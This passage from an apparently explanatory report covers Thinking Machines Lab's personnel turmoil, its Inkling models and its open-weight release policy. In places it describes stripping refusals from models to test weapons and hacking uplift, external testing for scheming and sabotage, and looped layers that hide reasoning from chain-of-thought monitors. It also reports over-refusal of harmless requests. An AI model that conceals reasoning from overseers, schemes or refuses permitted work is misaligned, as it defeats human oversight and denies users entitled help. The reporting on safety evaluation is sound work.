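The claim that he was talking to a competitor is much better supported, since Zoph has described approaching Altman, and Simo confirmed that OpenAI had been arranging the hire for weeks. This was not necessarily misconduct, because employees often look for new jobs without telling their employer. But Murati could reasonably object to her chief technology officer talking to a direct rival, alongside two senior colleagues, while she was trying to raise money on the strength of the team.

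An unnamed source also made an unproven allegation about confidential information, which would be far more serious if true. The job talks are not evidence for it, because a researcher can discuss a position with a rival without disclosing anything confidential.

OpenAI took Zoph's side. In a memo to staff, Simo wrote that Zoph told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving and that she fired him on Wednesday. Simo mentioned the reports of "unethical" reasons for the firing and added, "We do not share these concerns," according to Bloomberg's report of the memo, which Kahn and Goldman quoted. Her timeline supports Zoph's claim about the order of events. But she probably learned what happened in the meeting from Zoph or the two men who joined OpenAI with him, so the memo is not independent confirmation. OpenAI also had an interest in defending someone it had just hired. Simo did not say whether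 OpenAI had investigated the accusation.

Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, left the lab the next day, and Guy also went to OpenAI. The Times reported that about nine more employees, out of a staff of roughly 100, had moved to OpenAI or received offers from it. Tulloch had already gone to Meta, so the lab had lost three of its six founders in four months. Murati, Schulman and Lilian Weng remained.

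Several investors told The Information that the announcement had taken them completely by surprise. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman suggested that Simo had seen a chance to damage the lab's fundraising by hiring its prominent staff, though this is one person's guess at her motives. Either way, the timing was clearly bad for Murati, because investors in a company with one product are paying largely for its people.

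### OpenAI again, then Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, Zoph reported to Simo, who led the company's product work, and Metz and Schoenholz reported to him. Kahn and Goldman saw this as a possible sign that the three wanted to do more applied work than they could at Thinking Machines, since they would otherwise have joined Mark Chen's research division. OpenAI soon put Zoph in charge of its push to sell AI to businesses. According to The Verge's *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*, the job mattered because OpenAI had promised to drop "side quests" and concentrate on sources of revenue such as business customers and coding before going public.

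Zoph left OpenAI in June 2026. According to AInauten's summary of The Verge's report, OpenAI confirmed the departure, and Zoph posted a farewell on the company's internal Slack but did not immediately answer a request for comment. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* called the exit unexplained and said Zoph had left Thinking Machines over "alleged misconduct", without mentioning that he denied it.

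On 26 August 2026 Zoph announced that he was joining Google DeepMind as vice president of research. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* reported that neither he nor Google had said much about what he would work on. However, Yang (2026), writing in Chinese for the news site DoNews, reported that Google spokesman Thomas Schoenfelder said the company looked forward to Zoph bringing his expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training to the team behind Gemini, Google's main family of models.

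The move weakens the idea that Zoph left Thinking Machines to work on products. Within five months he had given up a senior commercial job, and two months later he took a research post at Google. He may have changed his mind, or disliked selling to businesses in particular. No comment by Zoph about Thinking Machines Lab has emerged from either the June departure or the August announcement.

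## The lab's models and safety work after Zoph left, January to December 2026

Thinking Machines Lab released its first models half a year after dismissing Zoph, when Soumith Chintala was chief technology officer. The lab was planning its own models before Zoph left, so some of the groundwork may date from his time. The lab's unsigned announcements don't show how much either man shaped the models.

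By June 2026 the lab had also previewed what it calls interaction models, meant for live collaboration with people. In Granted AI's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants*, a copy of the lab's call for proposals, the lab defines interactivity as a model's ability to communicate in real time, through different media, in a way people find intuitive. It criticizes most AI research for pursuing intelligence and autonomy instead. It offered outside researchers several grants of $100,000, each with $25,000 in Tinker credits. This work follows directly from the founding text, in which the lab favored multimodal systems that work with people.

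The lab now describes its mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment". Customization fits this wording, since a model that its owner can reshape is more likely to do what the owner wants. The wording doesn't mention wider understanding of AI, the first of the founding goals. But the founding page was still online in July 2026, so the lab had not withdrawn the older aims.

The lab trained its models on Nvidia's newest hardware, which highlighted the two companies' partnership, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Nvidia had also invested in the lab's seed round.

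### Inkling

The lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model, the type Zoph had worked on at Google. It has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them, about 4%, to process each token. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the router sends each token to 6 of 256 experts, and two more process every token.

Anyone may download Inkling, but few people own a machine with enough memory to run it. The saving in calculation does not reduce the memory needed, because different tokens need different experts and the operator has to keep all 975 billion weights loaded. At two bytes each, the weights take up 1.95 terabytes. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists a requirement of 2 terabytes, or sixteen of Nvidia's H200 processors. A compressed version needs 600 gigabytes.

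The lab pre-trained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. In the final phase it also used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, as Axios reported. Inkling accepts text, images and sound but produces only text, so it is not yet the live collaborator that the lab is aiming for in its interaction research.

Thinking Machines conceded in its launch announcement, *Inkling* (2026), that the model was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommended it as a base for customization. In one demonstration, staff asked Inkling to fine-tune itself into a model that never uses the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training data and the test, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights.

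Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, likewise described a model built for firms to fine-tune. The weights are free, and the lab presumably means to earn money from the fees customers pay to fine-tune them on Tinker. However, competitors such as Together AI can sell the same service.

The lab's own test results support its modest claims about Inkling. For each test, the table compares Inkling with the best of five open-weight rivals and the best of three closed models.

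| Test | Inkling | Best open-weight rival | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM 5.2) | 53.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 77.6% | 80.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 95.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 43.9% | 57.0% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 77.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| AA-Omniscience (facts, with a penalty for errors) | 2.1 | 6.0 (Kimi K2.6) | 40.0 (Claude Fable 5) |
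| FORTRESS (resisting harmful requests) | 78.0% | 77.6% (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | 96.0% (Claude Fable 5) |

Inkling is weak on factual accuracy, mainly in comparison with closed models. Its AA-Omniscience score is near zero, which means it gave roughly as many wrong answers as right ones, and most of its open-weight rivals did no better. Inkling resisted harmful requests better than the other open-weight models in the comparison. It also answered 95.9% of the harmless requests in the same test, while Claude Fable 5, the most resistant model, answered only 55.1%.

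The independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave Inkling a score of 41 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Inkling-Small, which the lab released on 30 July, has 276 billion weights and scored 40, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). The smaller model did slightly better on some reasoning tests and worse on factual knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*.

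### What the lab released, and the complaints about it

The lab published Inkling's weights under Apache 2.0, a license that allows commercial use and modification. The main open-source programs for running language models supported Inkling from the first day. The release did not include the training data or, as far as its documentation shows, the code that produced the model. The lab also has a model spec, which one of its outside testers used as a standard, but appears not to have published it.

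Simon Willison liked the release and thought Inkling looked competitive with Chinese open-weight models. But he also complained that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and that the separate document on training data had "almost nothing of interest in it" (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). The model card describes the data as coming from public sources, third parties and synthetic generation, which would be true of almost any large model.

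AIAL's *Inkling* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, was slightly more favorable. It gave the training-data summary a C+ for both transparency (67%) and usefulness (71%), and took off points mainly for general statements where the standard template encourages detail. The section on data scraped from the web scored only 40% for usefulness. Raschka, a machine learning researcher who wrote notes on the model's design, found that the lab had published no experiment with and without the small components added to Inkling's layers to mix information from neighboring tokens, so nobody outside can tell how much they help. The lab had set out to narrow the gap in scientific understanding, so it could have been expected to do better on both the data summary and the experiments.

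The other complaint was about the license. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions for anyone who downloads the weights or a modified version of them. Among many other things, it bans helping to create mass-casualty weapons or cyberweapons, and disabling the model's safeguards to do something the policy forbids. The Apache 2.0 license has no such restrictions. A user on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, argued that the lab should either state clearly that extra terms apply or stop using the Apache label. No reply from the lab is known.

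xlr8harder's *Inkling* is an independent copy of the full weights, offered under Apache 2.0 alone. Its operator expressly declines to impose the lab's policy. Whether the policy would bind a person who downloads that copy is a legal question, but in practice the policy does very little to prevent misuse.

### A policy for releasing weights

Thinking Machines published its main defense of open release, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, on 31 July, the day after Inkling-Small came out. The paper argues that open models spread the ability to develop AI beyond a few companies and let outsiders inspect and revise the choices built into a model. It also accepts the main objection, that criminals can use the weights too and that release is irreversible. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Defenders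 could use open models of that strength to patch flaws, but attackers could use them to exploit unpatched systems. The lab does not claim to know which effect would be larger, and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe.

Its answer is to ask whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready. For Inkling, the deciding question was whether release would add "material incremental risk" beyond that of open-weight models already available. This is a sensible test for a single decision, since withholding a model protects nobody if an attacker can download an equally useful one. It works less well as a rule for a whole industry, because if every developer compares its model with the latest releases, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

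The lab first ran three sets of internal tests. One measured the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. Another covered ordinary harmful requests and misbehavior when using software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The lab found both models in line with other open-weight models in all three.

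Four outside organizations then tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the lab's model spec;
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety;
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking;
- Apollo Research tested for loss of control, including scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own), sabotage and awareness of being tested.

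According to the lab, none of the testers found abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow or, where relevant, safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. The lab chose testers with suitable expertise and gave them access early enough to matter. But it summarized their findings in a single sentence and gave no scores, so readers have to trust its summary. The model card lists one fault: Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are indirect or framed as role-play. It recommends that developers add separate filters instead of relying on the model's refusals.

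The most informative test examined what the models could do if a user removed those refusals. The lab fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then reran the weapons and hacking tests. A model that declines to explain a nerve agent may still know how to make one, and testers can't tell until they remove the refusal. Thinking Machines reports that the altered versions gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

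This is better evidence than any refusal score, but the lab describes training the models to be willing and does not mention training them to be more skilled. A determined group could also fine-tune Inkling on specialist biology or hacking material, and the published results give little indication of how much that would help them.

The lab would prefer models that never had the dangerous knowledge. It hypothesizes that some of this knowledge, especially in biology, consists of particular protocols, reagents and experimental results that a model learns from particular documents and could not easily work out by reasoning. If so, a developer could remove those documents before pre-training and lose little else. The post cites *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study in which such filtering lowered scores on tests of harmful knowledge and left unrelated abilities intact. The lab calls this an open question,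 because a capable model might reconstruct what the developer removed, and dangerous and ordinary knowledge may be too entangled to separate. The idea also seems less promising for hacking, which relies heavily on general programming skill. The lab does not say that it filtered Inkling's data this way, and the model's card mentions only filtering to "advance safety or other objectives".

The rest of the policy is staged access. A developer can first let a limited group use a model over the internet, then open that monitored service to everyone, and release the weights last. Early access gives defenders time to find and patch flaws, as Anthropic did by offering Mythos Preview to selected organizations first. A service like Tinker adds a step between letting customers only send questions and publishing the weights, and its risk falls between the two. The policy also suits the lab commercially,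 since it earns money from Tinker during the stages when nobody else can host the model.

Thinking Machines says its policy is "not a complete release standard". The policy leaves out the hard parts: what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertain results, which new abilities should halt a release and how to measure whether society is ready. Without these details, no one can show that the lab has broken its policy, because almost any decision is compatible with choosing "the most open option the evidence supports". The lab promised a fuller framework with access criteria and conditions for stopping.

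### Safety grants and the second generation

In August 2026 the lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits for work on the safety of open-weight models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* suggested, among other directions, studying how to speed up defensive uses of AI more than offensive ones. Under the *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions*, the lab chooses the recipients at its sole discretion. Credits cover the computing costs of fine-tuning experiments, which are an obstacle for university groups, but they can't pay a salary. The lab's earlier interactivity grants were worth $100,000, not counting any credits.

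The lab first cited its staged release policy for a new model on 5 November, when it introduced Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion weights, 17 billion of them active. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) said the model would at first be available only through Tinker. The lab intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing and red-teaming were complete. Until then, customers could fine-tune the model but not download the results. It is unclear whether the lab met that schedule.

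The lab followed the policy by holding back the weights, which left the one irreversible step until last. But it opened the model to the public, including for fine-tuning, before the outside testers had finished, whereas it had said that they tested Inkling before deployment. It also named a release date before it had their results, which suggests that it expected the tests to confirm a decision it had more or less made. A week is very little time for defenders to learn anything from a new model, or for the lab to notice patterns of misuse.

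The stakes were somewhat higher this time because Inkling 2 Small was a stronger model. It scored 31 on a revised version of the Intelligence Index, where Inkling-Small scores 13. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) calculated that releasing the weights would make it the strongest open-weight model from outside China. Some Chinese open-weight models were still ahead of it, so the lab could keep arguing that it was adding little risk, but that argument will no longer hold if the lab overtakes them.

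Inkling 2 Small also made far fewer factual errors than Inkling-Small. Its hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of none, when it doesn't have the right one, fell from 61% to 27%. Accuracy rose only from 32% to 34%, while the share of questions attempted fell from 77% to 53%. The model made fewer errors mainly because it left more questions unanswered, which is a real improvement for most users.

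On 20 November the lab released Inkling 2 Mini, this time with open weights on the first day. The model is about 20 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) found that it matched Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B at about a sixth of the cost per task. It may matter more than the first Inkling did for the goal of putting AI in more hands.

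Inkling 2 Mini's design raises a safety problem of its own. The model has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times for every token, for a total of 48 layer passes. The extra passes let it do more reasoning before it writes anything. Developers rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, to notice when it is planning something it shouldn't, and they cannot read reasoning that never becomes text. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, pointed out that the lab had explained this trade-off itself.

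The lab also measured hidden reasoning in a research model that can run a variable number of loops. Going from one pass to three raised the length of task the model could handle without written reasoning from 16 seconds to 37, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). With more loops, the model's written reasoning became shorter but stayed legible, and the model showed no greater tendency towards sabotage. The amount of hidden reasoning therefore more than doubled but is small so far. Performance on one test of step-by-step reasoning kept improving up to ten loops, so developers will be tempted to add more. The lab released the research model too, so others can check these results.

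### The three founding safety promises

In 2025 the lab promised to prevent misuse of its released models while giving users as much freedom as possible. It has clearly given users that freedom, but it has replaced the promise to prevent misuse with a more modest aim, to release only models that add little to the existing danger. It tested seriously for added danger, with outside help and with the refusals removed. Its evidence supports the release of Inkling reasonably well, but the lab has not committed to any test result that would make it withhold a stronger model.

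The lab has partly kept its promise to share best practices and recipes for building safe systems. It has publicly explained its reasoning about release and outlined its tests, and its study of looped models is useful to any developer considering the same design. But it has not published enough for another company to repeat its weapons and hacking tests. In November the lab was still citing the July post as its approach, which suggests that it had not yet published the fuller framework.

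The third promise was to speed up alignment research elsewhere by releasing code, datasets and model specs. The *Tinker Cookbook* counts as code, and the grants and the looped research model help outside researchers in ways the founders had not mentioned. Open weights also help, because some experiments, such as tracing a refusal to a direction in a model's internal activity, require direct access to the model. But the lab is not known to have released any safety dataset or its model spec. Publishing the spec would take little effort and create no obvious danger, and without it outsiders cannot judge whether Inkling behaves as the lab intended.
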